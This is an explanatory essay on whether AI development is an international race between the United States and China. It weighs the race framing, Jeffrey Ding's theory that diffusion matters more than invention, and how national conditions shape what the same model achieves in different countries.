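# Is AI Development an International Race? National Conditions and the Case For and Against the Race Framing

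## What does it mean to call AI development an international race?

Artificial intelligence (AI) development covers doing research, training models, building data centres and putting AI systems to use. Governments, companies and journalists often describe it as a race between countries, especially the United States and China. Critics, including economists, diplomats and historians of technology, think this description is wrong, or that it fits one part of AI and is misleading about the rest.

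The best-known official statement of the race framing is *Winning the Race* (White House, 2025), the AI policy that the Trump administration released in July. Three senior officials signed its introduction, which opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They compare the contest with the space race, which they say America won, and call the plan a "roadmap to victory". Liu and Widder (2026) dispute this framing in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. They write that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes" and argue that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves more basic questions unasked.

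A few technical terms recur on both sides. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people, but since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Trump called his country the "world leader in superintelligence" at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026. He was praising the American AI industry, not claiming that it had built AI far more capable than people.

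*Compute* is the chips and data centres that companies need to train and run models. *Export controls* are legal limits on selling goods, in this debate mainly advanced AI chips, to particular countries. The American chip maker Nvidia, for instance, designed its H800 chip with reduced specifications so that it could sell it in China under US rules. Liu and Widder recount that the Chinese company DeepSeek then used H800s to train R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025. R1 is an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and run it on their own machines. The White House wants America to have leading open-weight models too, arguing that they could become global standards.

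### Five claims inside the metaphor

Someone who says that countries are racing to build AI is making at least five claims: that the countries share a goal, that they are taking the same route to it, that there is a finish line, that an observer can rank their positions, and that the first to arrive gains far more than the second. Different evidence bears on each claim, and some may be true while others are false.

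A race requires a shared goal. Two people running in the same park are not racing if one wants to catch a bus and the other wants exercise. For AI, the evidence of a shared goal lies in what governments write, fund and build. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) summarises a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. The EU papers stress social change, the Chinese papers economic transformation and the American papers growth, but all three sets treat AI as an instrument of national interest. These differences are more of emphasis than of aim, and strategy papers are weak evidence because governments write them partly to impress. China's spending and chips matter as much as its statements in judging whether it is pursuing AGI at all.

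Picturing the race as a single track implies that a country ahead in one respect is ahead in general, or soon will be. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, sees two contests with different rules and stakes, which call for different strategies, rather than one path that all states follow at different speeds. A forum in the journal *Geopolitics*, *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), divides the military side further, into overlapping competitions in fields such as nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. The single track is a fair picture if having the best models also gives a country the most productive firms and the most effective forces.

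Americans remember the space race as having a finish line, on the Moon in 1969. It is much less clear where an AI race would end. Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, quotes Dan Wang, who wrote a book comparing China and America. Wang sees no "clear end point or a shiny medal for first place" and prefers to talk of winning "the AI future", which includes spreading the technology through society as well as building good models. The finish line usually proposed is AGI. Defenders of the race framing can reply that a threshold may matter a great deal even if nobody agrees exactly where it lies.

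James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that observers of earlier arms races could count battleships, missiles or bombs. Even those counts could be wrong. American officials in the Cold War made policy around a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. With AI there are so many statistics, Lewis writes, that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, cites two figures from other sources that support his point. One 2024 count of notable machine learning models puts the United States first with 61 and China second with 15. The Government AI Readiness Index of the same year also puts the United States first, but China 23rd. Both figures are too old to settle who is ahead now, but they show how much a country's rank depends on what is measured. Comparing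 only the countries' best models gives a firmer answer. A *lead* in AI usually means how many months earlier one country's best models reached the level that another's have now.

The reward for coming first matters most in practice, because a government that thought second place nearly as good would have little reason to hurry. The White House officials write that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect broad economic and military benefits. Strictly speaking, that is a reward for size, which a country could collect without being first to anything. Lomasky, in *America's AI Race*, grants that being first has clear advantages but denies that the winner takes all.

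A far stronger idea is the *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Wang traces the term to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the scenario Wang describes, an AI past a certain threshold might improve itself into a superintelligence within weeks or hours, and whoever controlled it could then cripple an adversary's military command or gain a permanent lead in science. Wang doubts this, because Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, "but not by years". Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, they would probably develop superintelligence too, much as other countries built atomic bombs after America did.

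Roggeveen thinks the history of the atomic bomb supports both sides of the argument over whether coming first matters. The Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, so winning that race mattered. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, mattered as much in the Cold War. How much a country loses by developing a technology late therefore depends partly on the technology and partly on how hostile its rivals are.

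### Four contests that share the name

People use "AI race" for at least four different things, and an argument that works for one of them often fails for another.

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race strictly, as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, arising from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Each side must be reacting to the other. Huntington therefore did not count the US Navy's expansion in the 1880s and 1890s, which was apparently not a response to any other power. He also rejected the idea of a "general" arms race among many countries, since such a case is either not a race or a combination of several two-sided conflicts.

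His arms races have no finish line either. He listed 13 of them, from the Anglo-French naval race that began in 1840 to the nuclear race between the Soviet Union and the United States. According to a table by the editors who reprinted his essay in 1987, five of the 12 completed races ended in war, three ended in arms control agreements, and four petered out.

Most AI development does not meet Huntington's definition of an arms race. Lewis argues that AI is a software tool that dozens of private companies build for profit. When one American company buys more chips because another American company did, the purchase need not be a response to China, and the situation is rather like that of the US Navy in the 1880s. But some military work may well qualify. For example, He and Heeks cite the US Defense Department's 2023 strategy, which seeks "decisive superiority on the battlefield", and the shift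 of China's armed forces towards "intelligentized warfare". To the extent that each side is arming in response to the other, this is an arms race in the old sense. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, similarly conclude that this is not a classic arms race, but that there is clearly a competition over AI.

An *innovation race* is a term from economics for competition to develop new technology. It is the starting point of PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a 2025 article from a research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt and its co-authors, and the full version of the study of 34 strategy papers. The researchers found the economic term too narrow, because it leaves out geopolitics, and so they proposed a "geopolitical innovation race". It differs from an arms race in four ways:

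- The pay-off is uncertain. One country's gain can be another's loss, but cooperation can also leave everyone better off.
- The runners are networks of firms, ministries and universities, where an arms race has states that act as single units.
- Governments want wealth and status as well as security.
- Nobody has fixed what AI is for. Governments keep its meaning open, and only occasionally write about it as a weapon.

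The study is good evidence that governments do not think about AI only in military terms, but the strategy papers that Schmid and colleagues cite in their summary date from 2017 to 2021, before the current generation of models. The researchers also note that the American state and its AI industry have drawn closer since 2025. Their new term keeps the word "race", and they object much more to the comparison with weapons than to the idea of competition.

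A *race to AGI* comes closest to a foot race, since it has one goal and, in principle, one moment of arrival. The competitors are primarily laboratories, and countries are involved because each laboratory is subject to some government's laws. A "decisive strategic advantage" would matter most in this race. Wang writes that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to him once he learned that term.

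A *race to adopt* is about *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms, offices and public services. Economists call AI a *general-purpose technology*, like electricity, because many sectors can use it, but they benefit only as they reorganise around it. An essay from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) raises the question of why the arms race metaphor persists when AI is so obviously a general-purpose technology. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure* (2026) discusses a more varied AI market in which countries compete through adoption and application and leave the frontier to others. The White House officials want America to have the most powerful systems in the world, but they also write that the bottleneck today is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organisations and in sectors such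 as health care.

| Contest | What the runners try to do | Where it ends | What second place costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Match or exceed a rival's weapons | In war, in an agreement, or by petering out | Possibly defeat, if war comes |
| Innovation race | Bring out new technology first, while still trading and sharing some research | Nowhere; each new product starts another round | Markets and status, less whatever spills over from the leader |
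| Race to AGI | Build AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks | At AGI, if anyone can agree that it has arrived | Nearly everything if a decisive strategic advantage exists, a delay if it does not |
| Race to adopt | Put AI to work throughout the economy | Nowhere | Slower growth for a time |

Public discussion often switches between these meanings. When the American plan came out, The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the race was real and worth winning, and likened it to the arms race or the space race. These comparisons are very different, because only the space race had a definite goal, which was to land people on the moon.

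### How the framing spread

Histories of the AI race usually begin in July 2017, when China's State Council issued a national plan for a new generation of AI, aiming to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Lewis has this remark in mind when he insists that dominating AI will not make any nation "the ruler of mankind".

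Cold War language followed quickly. He and Heeks, who reviewed 62 academic publications on the subject, trace the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*. They think "competition" leaves open what is at stake, whereas "cold war" and "arms race" present the other country as a national security threat that calls for exceptional measures. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that the US Congress had set up, urged Washington to organise itself for a long technological contest with China.

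Within days of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, told the chamber that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that persuaded Americans they were falling behind. China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated R1 as having come out of nowhere and put China in front.

Liu and Widder compared how officials and ordinary internet users in the two countries talked about DeepSeek's R1 model. American officials treated the Nvidia chips behind R1 as evidence that export controls had gaps and needed tightening. Xinhua's writers treated the same chips as proof that the blockade had failed. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site, celebrated but noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software. On the American site Reddit, people discussed the share price of Nvidia, which lost nearly $600 billion in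 market value on 27 January 2025. The study shows that officials on both sides could use the same chips to support opposite accounts of who was ahead. Because it covers talk about only one model, it cannot establish that no contest exists.

The White House published its plan six months later, and the two sides of the argument have since become something like official positions. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a column in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, asked whether the leading powers could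 compete and cooperate without sliding into permanent confrontation. Rejecting the metaphor also suits China because the United States describes it as being behind. The objection has plenty of Western support too. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, Harding, Turobov and colleagues (2026) gathered essays against the metaphor, with contributors including a former Japanese foreign minister and two French special envoys for AI.

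*Mainframes*, a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, tried to measure how common the race framing was in its early years and what people wanted from it. The study searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019, in Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs*, for passages that present AI development as a race between two or more actors. It defined the framing broadly, counting phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry", whether the rivals were governments or companies.

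The number of articles with such language kept growing, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. This was two years before the Chinese plan and Putin's remark, so neither can have first prompted this language, at least in these outlets. The researchers also counted rivalry between companies, so some of the early peak may have little to do with countries. The sample contains no official documents or articles from the Chinese press, and it ends well before DeepSeek.

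The researchers also sorted the passages by purpose. Most writers used the language of competition to explain the state of the world. A growing share either used it to motivate some change or criticised the framing itself, and both were more common in *Defense One*, which mixes opinion with news, than in Reuters. The Americans who most often used it to motivate change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The non-Americans who did so most often came from the French and Russian governments.

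### Two tests

People use the word "race" both to explain AI development and to motivate decisions about it, and the two uses need separate tests. An explanation has to be accurate, so the test is which of the five claims hold, for which countries, and in which of the four contests. When people use the word to motivate, the test is whether acting on it leads to good decisions about matters such as spending, export controls and safety.

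Whether the race framing is accurate is a separate question from whether acting on it benefits a country. A country in a real race might still do badly by rushing if that made its AI systems unsafe. Exaggerated claims of a race might lead a country to build power stations it needed anyway.

Liu and Widder argue that officials invoke the race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof that the race is real. If they are right, governments that act on the description make it more accurate, and a large American or Chinese AI budget in 2026 is not enough to show whether the two countries would have raced without such talk.

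## Why would the same AI produce different results in different countries?

An open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1 is the same file in every country. Critics of the race framing argue that its results depend mostly on *national conditions*, meaning the wages, skills, infrastructure, institutions, laws and political aims that shape what a country does with AI. If they are right, knowing which country has the best model is little help in predicting which country will become richer or stronger because of it.

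### From a model to a result

An AI model produces results in a country only if it is available there, someone has a reason to use it, the necessary records and skills exist, and the law and the organisation permit its use. The same model can therefore produce results in one country but not in another where any of these conditions is missing.

Businesses may be allowed to download an AI model but still be unable to afford to use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the fullest version of the argument from national conditions. In his testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) said that China seemed to have a large "implementation gap": its laboratories had built language models, but small and medium-sized businesses could not yet use them cheaply enough.

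The reason to use AI is often cost. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) sets out the comparison that a firm makes. Suppose a task takes a worker one hour at an hourly wage *w*. With AI, the firm pays *c* for computing, including failed attempts, and still pays someone for a fraction *v* of an hour to check and correct the output. AI is at least as cheap as the worker when

*c* + *wv* ≤ *w*, which is the same as *c* ≤ (1 − *v*)*w*.

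The right-hand side is the value of the labour that the firm saves, so it rises and falls with the wage.

As a hypothetical example, a tool costs $3 a task and saves half an hour of work. At a wage of $30 an hour, the half hour is worth $15, so an employer gains $12 each time someone uses the tool. At $2 an hour, the half hour is worth $1, so an employer loses $2. The break-even wage is $6 an hour, so two employers can both be right to make opposite decisions about the same tool. The result depends heavily on the tool's price, however, and at 50 cents a task both employers should buy it.

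Firms also face fixed costs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) points to the cost of hiring and keeping engineers to develop AI for a firm's own field, which can make adoption a bad investment even when the running costs alone would justify it. A large bank can spread that cost over millions of tasks, far more than a small clinic has.

A weak economy can also give companies less reason to use AI. Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation will prevent China from leading such a revolution, despite the sensation DeepSeek caused. A factory that cannot sell what it already makes has less use for a tool that would let it make more, though it might still want the tool to cut costs.

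Records and skills are harder to measure. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a large language model to judge 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 economies. A task counted as "exposed" if existing technology could credibly take over or reorganise a real share of the labour under local conditions. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the judgements were "exposed" by the American standard but not by the local one, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The model's explanations suggest that this gap arises because machinery, digital records and connected systems make automation more feasible, while reliance on local knowledge and trusted relationships makes it less so.

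The researchers compared the language model's labels with surveys of firms to check whether its judgments of what is feasible in countries like South Sudan were only stereotypes about poor countries. They tested each country using a statistical model fitted without that country's data. The country-specific scores predicted how sophisticated firms' technology was better than scores that were the same for every country in 11 of 12 countries, and they improved predictions of reported AI use in 19 of 23. This is fairly good evidence that the labels reflect real differences between countries, but it does not show that missing records or machinery cause them. The labels also cover all automation, and AI is central to only about 35% of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries, compared with more than 70% in the richest.

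Conditions also differ between industries in the same country. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) uses data on Chinese listed firms, patents and job advertisements. It finds that firms got significantly more innovation and productivity from their AI investments in fields where AI was already mature and fitted to the industry's practices. Even firms with strong AI capabilities could not get the full benefit in other fields. A national average can therefore hide differences in how ready industries are for AI.

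Even when a firm has the reason, records and skills to use AI, the law may hinder it. In a 2024 Economic Innovation Group podcast, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding said that China's rules on politically sensitive content had imposed very high costs on companies offering language models, because the models' output is hard to predict.

People inside organisations can resist too. In an interview with Ding on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, the host quoted the historian Elting Morison on the iron trade's slow move to steel. Everything was in place for the move in 1857, but it took decades because ironworkers' security depended on habits and hierarchies that steel threatened. Ding replied that AI would require such a change in every industry it affects. He added that latecomers may have an advantage, because countries without old institutions to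 protect may find it easier to reorganise. Poorer countries will not necessarily be slower at this step.

The same use of AI can also have different kinds of effect. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) argues that whether AI replaces workers or helps them depends on how organisations redesign jobs and what institutions reward. Anthropic (2025), the American company that makes the Claude models, found that people in countries with little Claude use were more likely to hand over whole tasks, while people in countries with heavy use more often worked back and forth with the model. This difference remained after Anthropic adjusted for the different mix of tasks.

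Political aims also matter. Ding agrees that Chinese facial recognition would not by itself make Zimbabwe more authoritarian. But he doesn't think technology is infinitely flexible, and he expects technologies like AI to affect societies in fairly regular ways.

### How much can use matter?

*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) describes a country's total gain from AI as a sum over types of application: the number of applications of each type, multiplied by the effect of that type. A much cruder formula is enough to show why use matters:

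gain = share of tasks AI can help with × share of those tasks where people use it × saving on each.

The numbers in this illustration are again invented, and the formula treats all tasks as equally costly.

| | Tasks AI can help with | Share where people use it | Saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Country B, same model | 20% | 20% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Country B, better model | 20% | 20% | 35% | 1.4% |

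With the same model, Country A gains two and a half times as much as Country B. A better model barely helps Country B. Without wider use of AI, Country B would need a model that saved 75% on each task to catch up. Country A could use a model that saved only 14% on each task and still match Country B using the better model.

The calculation assumes that a better model changes only the saving. In practice, a better model would probably also help with more tasks and attract more users. If Country B's better model raised both shares to 30%, its gain would be 3.15% and it would overtake Country A. The example therefore shows that use can matter more than quality, but not whether it does in practice.

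If a country is held back by how its firms use AI, giving them cheap access to it may not help much. *From the firm- to the application-level* makes this objection to current policies, most of which subsidise access to tools. Where firms lack organisational capacity and knowledge of their own field, governments would do better to support good management, redesigned workflows and the spread of good practice.

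### Ding's theory

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding examines how technological revolutions change which country leads the world economy. He argues against the *leading-sector* account, common among scholars of international relations. It holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a new, fast-growing industry, such as cotton textiles, chemicals or consumer electronics. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of this view: great powers have become dominant through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

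A government that believes this will spend heavily on cutting-edge research and try to stop discoveries from leaking to rivals. Ding thinks this belief is behind American export controls on chips.

Ding's own account is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These technologies have uses in many sectors, keep improving for a long time, and depend on complementary inventions in those sectors. Ding compares AI with electric vehicles, which are important but have essentially one use, transport. He expects advances in AI to change how companies make electric vehicles, but he expects electric vehicles to do little for AI. He also cites data showing that the patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of fields than those that cite biotechnology patents.

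General-purpose technologies take a long time to raise productivity, and the electrification of factories shows why. A steam-powered factory had one central engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Factory owners at first replaced the engine with an electric one but kept the shafts and belts, and productivity hardly improved. The gains came when they gave each machine its own electric power and rearranged the whole factory. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, dates the electrical generator to 1871 and the widespread electrification of American industry to decades later. Ding expects AI to take several decades too.

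On this theory, the countries that spread the technology through the whole economy fastest benefit most. Factors such as openness to trade and links between universities and firms affect the speed, but Ding concentrates on what he calls *skill infrastructure*, the education and training that give many people the engineering skills a technology requires. He writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most" when the aim is widespread adoption. A new engineering discipline turns the best practices of a few experts into standard methods that ordinary firms can apply. Mechanical engineering did this for machinery, electrical engineering for electricity and computer science for computers.

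The theory also implies that no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of the growth in total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) in a group of rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. If that is even roughly right, a country gets most of its technological progress from foreign ideas, and how well it absorbs them matters more than whether it has them first.

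### The historical cases

According to Wellisz's summary, Ding attributes the rise in British productivity after the cotton boom of the Industrial Revolution to the gradual spread of iron machinery across many industries. Textiles account for only a small part of that rise, although cotton is the usual example of a leading sector because it grew spectacularly after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. Britain's advantage was that its mechanics and machinists were better trained on average, partly thanks to evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. It did not have better inventors, since France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs.

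The period from 1870 to 1914 fits the leading-sector account even less well. Germany led the world in chemistry, and the United States sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. But it was the United States that overtook Britain in economic efficiency. Ding argues that this happened because American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. The country had trained many mechanical engineers for this work, at publicly supported "land-grant" universities as well as elite ones.

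Japan is the hardest case to explain with leading-sector theory. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and more Americans feared Japan's rise than the Soviet threat, according to a poll Ding mentions on ChinaTalk. Japan reached about 90% of American total factor productivity, then stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that it fell behind in computerising the rest of its economy, especially services. Its education ministry controlled the software curriculum and favoured a few centres of excellence, and restrictive immigration policies kept out foreign engineers. In the United States, universities could set their own curricula, and many software engineers came from abroad.

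The Soviet Union shows how misleading measures of invention can be. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and it had launched the first satellite. But under central planning, small and medium-sized firms had little reason to adopt new methods on their own initiative, and the country never built an economy around satellites as the United States did.

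These cases are good evidence against the simple idea that the leading inventor becomes the leading economy. They are weaker evidence that engineering skills explain the outcome, since the countries differed in many other ways. On a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding himself said that his book does not try to explain in general why Britain became a great power, only how technology drove its rise, if it did.

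### What would count against it?

In a paper quoted by ChinaTalk, Ding predicts that a rising power that is good at invention but bad at adoption, which he calls a "diffusion deficit", is less likely to sustain its rise than its inventions suggest. He expects a country with the opposite pattern, a "diffusion surplus", to be more likely to do so than its inventions suggest. It would be strong evidence against his theory if a country that was bad at adoption kept catching up in productivity for decades, or if a country with plenty of ordinary engineers and rapid adoption saw no benefit in productivity.

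In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) doubt that the book's theory is easy to test in advance. Drezner objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. If green energy turned out to be more widely useful than AI, a country might need different institutions to spread it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which arrangements count as good skill infrastructure. Otherwise, researchers could call a country's institutions good simply because the technology spread there.

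Ding replies to Drezner that researchers have developed early indicators, such as how many different kinds of patents use a technology's vocabulary. He concedes to Wei and Solingen that he does not specify the arrangements, which have changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees. This matters for AI because the useful skills may not be engineering skills. Ding himself has said that adopting AI agents might depend largely on communicating well.

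David Kang, also in the roundtable, explains Japan's stagnation differently. He thinks Japan was never likely to catch up, because its population was much smaller than America's and its governments avoided economic reforms. Ding replies that the challenge was real despite the smaller population, because in the early 1990s Japan's economy was 71% of the size of America's and its output per person was about 85% of the American level. He doesn't address the missing reforms in his reply, though he has acknowledged elsewhere that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stagnation. Japan is therefore clearer evidence against the leading-sector account than for Ding's.

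China is the most important current test of Ding's theory. In 2023 he told the senators that China had a diffusion deficit. He had divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into invention and diffusion, and averaged each country's world rankings in each group. China's average rank was 13.8 on invention, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, against America's 26.9. These figures are dated, since the index came out before the current generation of AI models. More recently, some American writers have urged the United States to copy China's focus on practical applications, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. If these writers are right about China, Ding's theory could still be true, but it would no longer favour the United States.

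Ding also acknowledges limits to the theory. It concerns economic growth, and he told the senators that it applies less to prestige, supply chains and military power, where an emphasis on invention may be right. He added that invention and diffusion often go together, because the country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it.

### Does it follow that there is no race?

Even if the same model makes one country 3.0% better off and another 1.2%, the two countries might still be racing. Runners in the same race also differ in strength and finish with different times.

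Many people who emphasise national conditions accept the race framing. Guo and Xu write about why China cannot "win". *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, treats the use of cheap open models in Chinese factories as part of a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades. Ding calls adoption a "marathon competition", and he wrote in his reply to the roundtable that the United States was well placed to win the "AI diffusion race".

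A critic who denies that there is a race therefore needs to show something further, for example that countries want different things from AI and so have no common goal. Different results cannot establish this, because two countries may want the same thing and succeed to different degrees.

Another possible premise is that using a frontier model well is worth much more than getting it first. In the first illustration, the better model is worth 0.2 percentage points to Country B, while matching Country A's level of use would be worth 1.8. Ding's history supports this premise for economic growth because adoption takes decades and ideas cross borders, so a country that gets a model a few months late has plenty of time to catch up. A critic who accepts this premise can reject the claim that the first country to arrive gains far more than the second.

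Even if the premise is true, there would still be a race to adopt AI. If differences in growth eventually become differences in power, governments have a reason to compare their own adoption with their rivals'. The premise also has little bearing on an arms race or a race to AGI. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal in either if a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

The argument from national conditions is also a weaker objection to ranking countries than it may appear. Garg and colleagues attribute only 7.3% of the variation in exposure to particular combinations of occupation and country, after accounting for the general level of each. To a large extent, then, some countries may be better placed to automate than others, and they could be ranked. The ranking might still surprise people who look only at models or wages, since China had the largest share of exposed tasks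 of all 124 economies, at 61.6%. The wage example therefore applies more to differences between rich and very poor countries than to the contest between the United States and China.

### When the argument fails

The argument assumes that people have to supply whatever a model lacks. It would fail if AI could supply the missing skills and organisation itself, because use would then rise everywhere. Such an AI might digitise paper files, write the software to connect the records, check its own work and plan how to reorganise an office. A firm would no longer need an engineering team to get started. In the first illustration, if use rose to 50% in both countries, both would gain 3.0% from the same model. A country with the better model would gain 3.5%, and differences between countries would come from the models themselves.

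Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might become the main driver of its own spread. Ding says that many people in American national security circles make a stronger claim, that self-improving AI would quickly give one country the equivalent of a hundred million programmers and a decisive strategic advantage. In 2024 he answered that putting AI to work would be messier than this, since people would still have to monitor the systems and reorganise around them. But he added that it was hard to say and that he considered neither side definitively wrong. His historical cases cannot settle the question, because no earlier general-purpose technology could do the work of the engineers who installed it.

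Some national conditions would still matter even if AI were very capable. If the $3 tool needed no human checking and saved the whole hour, it still would not be worth buying where labor costs $2 an hour. Governments could still forbid particular uses, and managers and professions could still obstruct them, as the ironworkers did with steel. AI use would rise everywhere only if AI became cheap as well as capable and the people in charge allowed it.

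Defenders of the race framing claim that AI is moving toward supplying the engineering skills and good records that some countries lack. If they are right, AI use should grow fastest in those countries, because they have the most to gain. If the countries that already have skills and good records keep pulling ahead as the models improve, the argument from national conditions still holds.

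## Are the United States and China trying to reach the same goal?

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, thinks the United States and China are largely pursuing different goals. In a March 2026 commentary, *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes American technology companies as spending enormous sums in the hope of building AGI, while Chinese companies mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. If he is right, critics of the race framing can argue that the two countries have no common goal, which is a stronger objection than saying that the same AI yields different results in different countries.

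### Three Chinese races

Efficiency means getting more performance from fewer chips. Many Chinese models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which makes a large model cheaper to run by using only some of its parameters on each piece of text. Chinese laboratories also use quantization, which stores parameters as less precise numbers. This saves memory and may allow a model to run on a personal device instead of in a data centre.

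Chan uses "adoption" to mean getting people in China and abroad to use Chinese models. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the companies that give them away hope to earn money from services built around them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Physical integration means putting AI into cars, phones, delivery vehicles and robots. The Chinese robot maker Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

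In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan (2026) compared American and Chinese companies' AI spending plans. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026 alone. That averages about $163 billion a year per American company and $18 billion a year for Alibaba, a ratio of nine to one. This comparison leaves out other Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, so it does not give the ratio between the two countries. After the four American companies reported their first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their plans higher, at about $725 billion.

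This spending shows how much American companies expect from AI, but it does not show that all of them are buying chips to reach AGI. Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to other businesses and would want many new data centres even if they expected AI to remain an ordinary business tool.

The races that Chan says China is running also overlap with a race to AGI. A laboratory that gets more out of each chip can train a more capable model with the chips it has, so efficiency may be a way to pursue AGI with fewer chips. Chan told the committee that Chinese companies had resorted to efficiency methods "in an effort to keep pace with American AI labs". Adoption and physical integration are more likely to be separate goals, since a company can sell millions of AI phones without getting any closer to AGI.

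### One track or several?

Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist and former senior Pentagon official, makes a different objection in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He thinks the United States and China "are not converging on the same path to AI leadership". They are competing over the most advanced models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology and standards other countries use, and over building AI into factories, vehicles and weapons. An edge in one area does not automatically bring an edge in the others.

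Kahl therefore thinks what he calls an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity is more likely than a clear victory for either side. American companies would keep their lead in advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would spread cheaper and slightly less advanced technology worldwide and put AI into machines and infrastructure. He thinks the best American and Chinese models already differ only marginally for many everyday uses, such as summarising documents or writing routine code.

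This is an argument against the single track, but not against a shared goal. Two governments could both want to lead in everything and end up leading in different things. Kahl still thinks in terms of contests between the two countries, and *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he wrote with Jim Mitre, counts at least five. The argument also depends on the contests staying separate, which they would not if AI could reorganise factories by itself.

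### Why companies in the two countries behave differently

American AI companies can raise far more money than Chinese ones. According to Chan (2026) in *Does China care about AGI?*, the idea that AGI may be close is a powerful driver of American share prices and spending on data centres. An American executive who promises AGI may therefore find investors to fund the attempt, while a Chinese start-up with less capital has more reason to sell something useful now.

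A lack of advanced chips limits Chinese companies even when they have money. American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, and US-led restrictions stop Chinese chipmakers from buying the best chipmaking machines, made by the Dutch company ASML. The chipmakers have to make their most advanced chips on older machines, so fewer of them work and each working chip costs more. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to approved customers in China. According to Brookings, Beijing then limited imports to favor the domestic chip industry.

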